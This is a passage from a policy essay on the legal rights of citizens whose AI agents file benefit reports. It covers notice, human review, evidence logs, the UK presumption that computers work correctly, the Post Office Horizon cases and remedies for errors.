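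| Australia | Where a particular statute allows it | Ordinary review, if there is a "decision" |

### Whether telling the agent is telling the person

All these protections depend on the person finding out about the decision. If she has a lawyer authorized to receive her letters, a notice to the lawyer normally counts as a notice to her. An AI agent has no such legal role, so a notice will usually count once it reaches her account or address, even if only the agent reads it.

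The appeal period can start in different ways. Under Germany's general procedure law, a decision in an online portal can take effect the day after the citizen or her authorised representative downloads it. An agent that downloads it with her login could therefore start the appeal period without her knowing. For German social benefits, the period can instead run from a few days after the office sends an alert, whether or not anyone opens the decision. She may still miss the deadline if the alert goes to an inbox that only the agent checks. US Social Security presumes that a person receives a letter five days after its date, but lets her show that it came later.

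An office's duty to notify a citizen should also depend on what the office knows. In *Jones v. Flowers* (2006), Arkansas sold a man's house for unpaid taxes after its certified letters came back unclaimed. The US Supreme Court ruled that a state that learns its notice has failed must take further reasonable steps to notify the owner. By analogy, an office should not assume that a citizen has seen its messages if it knows from a mandate that software handles them. If it sees only her ordinary login, it has no reason to suspect a problem.

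The simplest solution is to notify both the agent and the citizen. The New York rules in *Goldberg* required the city to send its decision to the recipient "and his representative, if any" before it stopped payments. An office could send the full decision to the agent and a short text message to the citizen, and start the appeal period only once it had sent both. Sending 100,000 texts at 0.05 each costs 5,000, which is worthwhile if it prevents three people from losing 1,950 each through a missed deadline.

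The deadline should still apply to people who ignore the text, because an office can't wait for everyone to confirm they have read their messages.

### Whether an agent can speak for the citizen

An agent can help a great deal with a written response. The Court in *Goldberg* considered written objections unrealistic because most recipients could not write effectively or afford help. An agent that drafts clearly in any language makes them more realistic. It could also interpret a technical notice. Given both years' calculations, it could have shown the Idaho participants that the model's starting figure had fallen by more than $30,000.

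Governments still need to offer hearings in person and explain decisions in plain language, because not everyone has an agent, and a notice that only software can understand does not inform the person who receives it. When a case depends on whether a person is telling the truth, the official also needs to question her. Her agent can repeat what she told it, but it did not see how far she could walk or who was staying in her home.

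It also matters who runs the agent that presents a citizen's case. The US Supreme Court refused to let caseworkers present a welfare recipient's side because they had usually gathered the evidence against her. The same objection applies when a government office's own agent helps a citizen reply to that office. An office should accept written arguments from a citizen's own agent if she has authorised them, but she should keep the right to appear herself.

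An agent alone would probably not satisfy the Idaho ruling either. The judge wanted a commitment from a competent person. A service coordinator described the hours it takes to collect records, persuade care providers to testify and prepare them for the hearing. Software could collect many of the records, but it could not take responsibility for a participant who did not understand that an appeal was under way.

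### When software files and software decides

In the averaged-earnings case, the woman's agent sent 26 reports, and the office's software could have paid her 26 times without anyone reading a single report. A rule that requires human review only when an office refuses or cuts a benefit would not have helped her until the office demanded its money back.

Her use of an agent does not reduce her rights under the GDPR, because those rights depend on how the office makes its decision. The office also should not treat a box the agent ticked as her explicit consent to an automated decision, unless she had specifically agreed to it.

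European data protection regulators expect a human reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the outcome, so an official's signature alone does not prove meaningful human involvement. The reviewer also needs enough time to check the decision. Nevada planned to use a Google tool to read the transcripts and evidence in unemployment appeals and recommend a decision, which reportedly cut the work from several hours to five minutes. State officials stressed that a human referee would review every decision, but five minutes is hardly long enough to check a recommendation against a transcript. Ho and colleagues also warn that people tend to rely too much on automated advice.

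Offices may not be set up to notice when review becomes a formality. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials from six agencies for *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*. Oversight mostly consisted of approvals at particular moments, such as the start of a project or the addition of a feature, and generally did not continue after launch. The sample is too small to represent the whole country, but overseeing a system only at such moments would be a problem if it changes with each update.

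An office can test whether its reviewers catch a tool's errors. If the tool gets 4,000 of 100,000 cases wrong and reviewers change only 100 of its recommendations, they are missing almost all the errors. The office could also add cases with known mistakes to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch.

A right to human review on request is harder to preserve if agents request it automatically after every refusal. Officials would have less time for each case, and their review could become as superficial as the one it was meant to replace. Offices could reduce the pressure by sending a case to an official, even if nobody has asked, when there is a specific warning sign, such as a report of 600 in a fortnight when the employer's payroll shows nothing. An official who rang the woman about the first such report could have stopped the other 25.

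## How errors are proved, corrected and compensated

Suppose that a year later the benefit office compares the woman's 26 reports with her employer's payroll and asks why she reported 600 every fortnight. She replies that she gave her agent the right payslips, but the office can see only that the reports came from her account. To find out who made the mistake, somebody has to compare what she gave the agent with what it sent, so both records must still exist.

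### Finding where a mistake began

A filing goes from the citizen to the agent to the office, and an investigator can follow the records in that order. Whoever produced the first record containing the error usually made it. If the woman uploaded payslips for 0 and 1,200 but the form that reached the office contains 600, the agent made the mistake. If she typed 600 into the chat, she did. If the agent sent 1,200 and the office's database contains 600, the office did.

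| Record | Who usually has it | How long it lasts | How she can get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her instruction | The provider | Often until she deletes the chat, plus about 30 days | Chat history or a data request |
| The facts she supplied | She, her employer and the provider | Three years for British payroll records; the provider decides for uploads | Payslips or a data request |
| The form as she saw it | Often nobody | As long as the agent keeps a screenshot | The agent's log, if there is one |
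| The form as sent | The office | As long as the case file | Her online account or a data request |
| Her approval | The provider, or the office if she signed | Varies | A data request |
| The agent's version and hidden instructions | The provider | The provider decides | Usually only through a court or tribunal |
| The office's processing | The office and its contractors | Varies | A data request or an appeal |

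The form as she saw it is the record most likely to be missing, and it matters a great deal in judging whether she was careless. She had a chance to notice the mistake if a confirmation screen showed "earnings: 600", but not if a message told her only that the report had gone through.

In the EU and Britain, anyone can ask a company or public office for a copy of their personal data. The copy is normally free and due within a month, or three if the request is complex. The agent's version number and hidden instructions may not count as the woman's personal data, so a provider could refuse to hand them over. In the United States, the Privacy Act gives citizens and permanent residents access to many federal records about themselves. It does not apply to private companies, though California and some other states have their own access laws.

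Providers and offices may also delete records too early. The EU's AI Act will require public authorities to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. An office that kept them for only six months and found the averaging after a year would already have deleted the logs for the first 13 reports. This duty will not usually cover a citizen's agent, because the high-risk category for benefits is limited to systems that authorities use or that others use on their behalf. American law requires paid human tax preparers to keep a copy of each return, or a list of their clients, for three years. A sensible minimum for agents would be the time the office has to reopen a case, which is four years for an ordinary mistake in a British tax return.

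Asking the agent why it reported 600 is a poor substitute for a log. A language model will produce a plausible reason even if it has no record of what happened, and the provider may have replaced the model since. Rerunning the agent on the same payslips is more useful, but it shows only how often the version tested makes the mistake.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that existing legal processes will be overwhelmingly inadequate for tracing an agent's actions to the person who should be liable. They propose a register that ties every agent to a legal person, with machine-readable rules that a system checks each time the agent acts. Such a register makes most sense when agents from several organisations work together. An ordinary benefit claim involves only one citizen, one office and one or two companies, so a tribunal could probably work out what happened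 if they had all kept records.

### The presumption that computers work

Since 2000, criminal courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. *Computer says guilty* (Green, 2023) quotes the older statement of the rule, which refers to "mechanical instruments". Before 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer document to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. In 1997, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended that Parliament repeal the section.

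According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may not have been working correctly, and the other side must then prove that it was. Raising that doubt is difficult because, as Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out, the necessary evidence is unlikely to be available to anyone without access to the system.

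The Post Office cases showed how much harm the presumption that computers are operating correctly could do. From 1999, Post Office branches used Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu. The self-employed subpostmasters who ran the branches had to cover any shortfall they were responsible for. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office demanded it from them and often prosecuted them. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) says there were reportedly more than 900 convictions between 1999 and 2015. The Post Office relied on the presumption in its prosecutions, according to *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* (Bentham's Gaze). Subpostmasters needed evidence of faults to challenge it, but Fujitsu held the error logs and detailed transaction data, and the Post Office controlled access to them.

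In December 2019, in a case brought by 555 subpostmasters, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls many times. The first volume of the public inquiry's report, published in July 2025, concluded that a number of Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original system could make errors. Yet the Post Office had maintained that the system's data was always accurate.

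Lawyers disagree about whether the presumption applies outside criminal courts. Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, described it as a rule of both civil and criminal law in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*. Mayer Brown says that nobody ever introduced such a presumption for civil cases. The answer may matter less than it seems, because a civil court can put the burden of proof on the individual for other reasons. In 2007 the High Court decided the Post Office's claim against Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Bridlington, for a shortfall of about £25,000. He had rung the Post Office's helpline dozens of times about the discrepancies. The judge held that he had to prove the branch accounts wrong because he had signed them. Castleton, who had no lawyer, lost the case and was bankrupted by the costs of £321,000.

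The woman with the averaged earnings is in a similar position, with 26 false reports in her name. A benefit tribunal is less formal than a court and can accept almost any relevant evidence, so the result would depend mainly on whether the panel asked how each figure was produced. The presumption could not settle a conflict between her agent's log and the office's database, because both come from computers.

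### Attempts to change the rule

The government asked for evidence on the presumption in January 2025. It wanted any reform to cover figures generated by software, including AI, but not material that a device only records, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025) argued in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence* that the presumption is poorly suited to opaque AI systems, and proposed three levels of scrutiny.

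In March 2026 members of the House of Lords tried to abolish it. Their amendment, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), would have allowed computer evidence in any of three situations:

- Nobody challenged it.
- The court thought that nobody could reasonably challenge it.
- The court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable.

After meeting the minister, Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, had the impression that she preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure. The sponsors withdrew the amendment. Lord Arbuthnot said the minister's route would leave the presumption in place, as Parallel Parliament records. Another peer asked how someone harmed by a glitch could make her case without proper access to the system, according to Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Bill*.

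The main objection to reform is the burden it would impose. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record a discussion of the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove in every case that a computer worked. That is a good reason not to bring back section 69, but a weaker one against the Lords' amendment, which would have required proof only when somebody raised a reasonable challenge. Lord Arbuthnot told the Lords that, according to the minister, France, Germany and India are stricter about computer evidence, and their criminal courts still function.

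The committee approved draft rules on computer evidence and hearsay for ministers to discuss with the peers. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which took effect on 5 October, left the part on hearsay unchanged, so the presumption appears to still be in force as of December 2026.

A proposed Rule 707 for American federal courts would hold some machine-generated evidence to the standards for expert witnesses. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026) recommended no action on it for now and announced further study.

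### Remedies in the order a citizen meets them

No country's system is typical, so the table takes each step from a real scheme in Britain, Germany or Australia.

| Step | Scheme | Time limit | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the filing | British income tax return | 12 months after the filing deadline | Replace the wrong figures |
| Pause recovery | Objection to a German benefit office's repayment demand | One month | Generally stop collection until there is a decision |
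| Internal review | Mandatory reconsideration of a British benefit decision | One month, or up to 13 with a good reason | Change the decision |
| Tribunal | First-tier Tribunal, Britain | One month after the review, or up to 13 with a good reason | Replace the decision, but not award compensation |
| Ombudsman | Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, Britain | 12 months after learning of the problem | Recommend an apology or payment |
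| Compensation | Australia's scheme for defective administration | No fixed deadline | Pay for losses the office caused |

Correcting a mistake early is by far the cheapest remedy. The woman's overpayment grows by a net 150 every four weeks, so if she had checked her agent's work after six reports, she would have owed 450 instead of 1,950. Withdrawing a filing can be harder. A British claimant can withdraw a benefit claim freely until the office decides it. An American whose agent claims a retirement pension too soon can withdraw the application within 12 months of becoming entitled, but has to repay everything the family received because of it.

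A pause on recovery matters more when an agent is involved, because the evidence takes time to arrive. A provider has at least a month to answer a data request, and the citizen often has only a month to object. She should therefore object first and send the log later. US Social Security also pauses recovery while it considers a prompt appeal or a request to waive the debt. A pause can encourage hopeless objections, since they delay repayment, but if the debt is real, the office loses little by collecting it a few months later.

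An internal reviewer normally sees only what the office received, so the citizen has to supply the agent's log. In Germany, a benefit office must correct a decision even after the deadline if it finds that it paid someone too little because it misapplied the law or relied on wrong facts. It must pay up to four years of arrears for most benefits and about one year for basic income support. People who deliberately gave false information lose this right. Under such a rule, the woman in the averaged-earnings case could claim the 150 she missed in each fortnight without work, because the false reports were not deliberate.

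The First-tier Tribunal can look at the facts afresh and order anyone in the country to produce documents. That could include a British provider that refused to disclose which version of its agent a citizen had used, but an order would be harder to enforce against a company abroad. Tribunals' own software can also fail, and Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* mentions a bug in the courts and tribunals service that caused evidence to be lost, overwritten or apparently lost. The tribunal for benefit appeals was reportedly the worst affected, so anyone who uploads an agent's log should keep a copy.

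All these steps can help with an agent's mistake, because they decide what the citizen was entitled to. An ombudsman instead examines whether the office behaved badly. The agent's error alone would not give the woman grounds for complaint, but she might have them if the office had ignored her warnings or silently blocked her agent. Even a successful complaint may not lead to compensation. In March 2024 the British ombudsman recommended payments of £1,000 to £2,950 to women whom the government had not properly told about a rise in their pension age. The government accepted that it had made mistakes, but in December it refused to pay.

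Australia's scheme, Compensation for Detriment caused by Defective Administration, is unusual because it pays for purely financial losses when the government has no legal duty to compensate anyone. It covers four kinds of failure:

- an unreasonable lapse in following existing procedures
- an unreasonable failure to have proper procedures
- incorrect or ambiguous advice
- an unreasonable failure to give proper advice

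A wrong answer from an office's own assistant should fit the third category, although the scheme was written with human officials in mind. A website that rejects an agent without telling anyone might fit the second. The scheme aims to put people in the position they would have been in without the failure, but it does not pay for distress or inconvenience alone. Payment is at the agency's discretion, and no tribunal can reconsider a refusal on its merits, though the claimant can complain to the Commonwealth Ombudsman. The scheme does not cover mistakes by a citizen's own agent, so the citizen can only claim against the agent's provider.

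### People who never find out

Every remedy in the table starts with somebody noticing a problem. People whose agent claimed too little rarely notice, because the payment arrives and looks normal.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) failed for decades to raise the state pensions of many married women, widows and people over 80. In 2021 the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, estimated that DWP had underpaid 134,000 pensioners by a total of more than £1 billion, with some errors dating back to 1985. Most did not know they had been underpaid. DWP began searching its records in January 2021 and paid arrears to people who had never complained.

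Reopening every affected case is the most complete group remedy, but the law can limit it. If a British tribunal or court rules that DWP has misread the law, people who did not challenge their own decisions can generally claim arrears only from the date of the ruling. This protects public budgets from the cost of past mistakes, but gives people who trusted the office less than those who appealed.

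In May 2024 Parliament passed an act that quashed hundreds of subpostmasters' convictions as a group, without anyone having to apply. Finding the people still took time. Lord Beamish told the Lords about a postmistress whom the Post Office had prosecuted in 1998 and who received the letter overturning her conviction in February 2026 (debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, 2026).

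The act also left out the roughly 100 subpostmasters whom DWP prosecuted, with the Post Office's support, in connection with benefit fraud. In July 2026, Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* reported delays in reviewing those cases.

Class actions are another way to reach people who have not complained. In the United States, a class action for damages usually includes everyone affected unless they opt out. In England, people normally have to join, as the 555 subpostmasters did. They settled for £57.75 million, but their lawyers and the investors who had funded the case took most of it, leaving about £20,000 each. *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) describes how these costs reduced what the subpostmasters received and how slow and adversarial the later claims process has been. Even a settlement that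 covers everyone can miss people if they have to register for the money, as happened with Robodebt.

A duty to search for similar errors would apply even if nobody sued. Britain's financial regulator already imposes something close to this. It requires firms to look for the causes of complaints and tells them to consider compensating customers who had the same problem but did not complain. If the provider of a benefits agent had a similar duty, one complaint about averaged earnings would require it to check every user with irregular pay.

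The provider should then tell its customers first, with a corrected form ready to send, because giving the office a list of their names could expose them to the kind of collective suspicion that Dutch parents faced. The office could promise not to penalise anyone who corrected the mistake within, say, three months. Some people who had been overpaid would ignore the message, so the provider should also tell the office which rule its agent had misread and when, without naming anyone. The office could then look for the pattern in its own data.

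### The averaged earnings with and without records

In the earlier example, the office has found the woman's 26 reports of 600. It first counts only the 13 fortnights in which it overpaid her and demands 3,900.

Suppose first that her provider keeps full records and an objection pauses recovery. She objects within the month, and the office deducts nothing. Her agent's log arrives three weeks later. It contains the correct payslips, 26 forms with the figure 600 and a confirmation screen that did not display the figure. The official recalculates her entitlement for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she received too little, reduces the debt to 1,950 and has no reason to penalise her. Repaying 50 a fortnight for 39 fortnights is inconvenient, but she ends up with what she was entitled to.

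Now suppose the provider has deleted the conversations and nothing pauses recovery. The office immediately starts deducting 100 a fortnight. She waits for the provider's reply before objecting, and by the time it tells her the records are gone, she has missed the deadline. The demand for 3,900 stands. Because she cannot show that the payslips she uploaded were correct, the office decides she was careless and adds a 20% penalty of 780. She pays 4,680, which is 2,730 more than in the first version.

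Of that difference, 1,950 comes from the missed deadline and 780 from the missing log. Her employer's payroll records could have proved what she earned in either version, so the log wasn't needed to calculate the debt, but it was the only good evidence of who had made the mistake.

### Who should keep the logs

A log detailed enough to clear the woman would also contain much that she might not want the office to see, such as a question about whether her boyfriend's visits affect her claim. Deleting a chat does not always destroy it. From May to September 2025, an American court required OpenAI to preserve conversations its users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times.

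Keeping records for only a limited time reduces the risk of misuse but can destroy evidence that would help the citizen. If a provider deletes everything after 30 days, nobody can misuse the woman's questions a year later, but there is also no record left to prove what she uploaded.

Citizens could instead hold the logs themselves, but a dishonest person could then edit the log before showing it to the office. Hash codes, the basis of selective disclosure, would help reveal such edits. The provider could calculate a code for each entry when the agent acts and keep only the codes and the agent's version number. If the citizen later changed her copy of an entry, its code would no longer match the provider's. She could also show the office the entries about her earnings and keep the others private.

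This would work well for people who look after their files, but many would lose the log when they lost their phone. The provider could store a backup that only the citizen can open, and delete it once the office can no longer reopen the case. The citizen could still hide an entry showing that she had typed the wrong figure, so the office might reasonably ask for every entry about the disputed filing. But it should not treat a lost log as proof of dishonesty.

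Estonia's data tracker lets people see which government agencies have looked at their personal data. It has been available on the state portal since 2017 and in the state's app since late 2025. It covers 22 databases, and agencies take part voluntarily. According to Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026), the justice and digital affairs minister, Liisa Pakosta, said the tracker had helped uncover several cases of misuse and a cyberattack. In November 2026 the government approved a bill that would extend it to about 300 databases, including those of the police and the Internal Security Service. People under surveillance would learn of it only after the proceedings had ended. Parliament still has to pass the bill.

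The tracker could help in a dispute over an overpayment. If the woman lived in Estonia and the tracker showed that the benefit office had looked up her payroll data in March, she could argue that the office could have noticed the mistake then, nine months before it demanded the money. The tracker would not show what an agent had sent or how an office had used the data it looked up.
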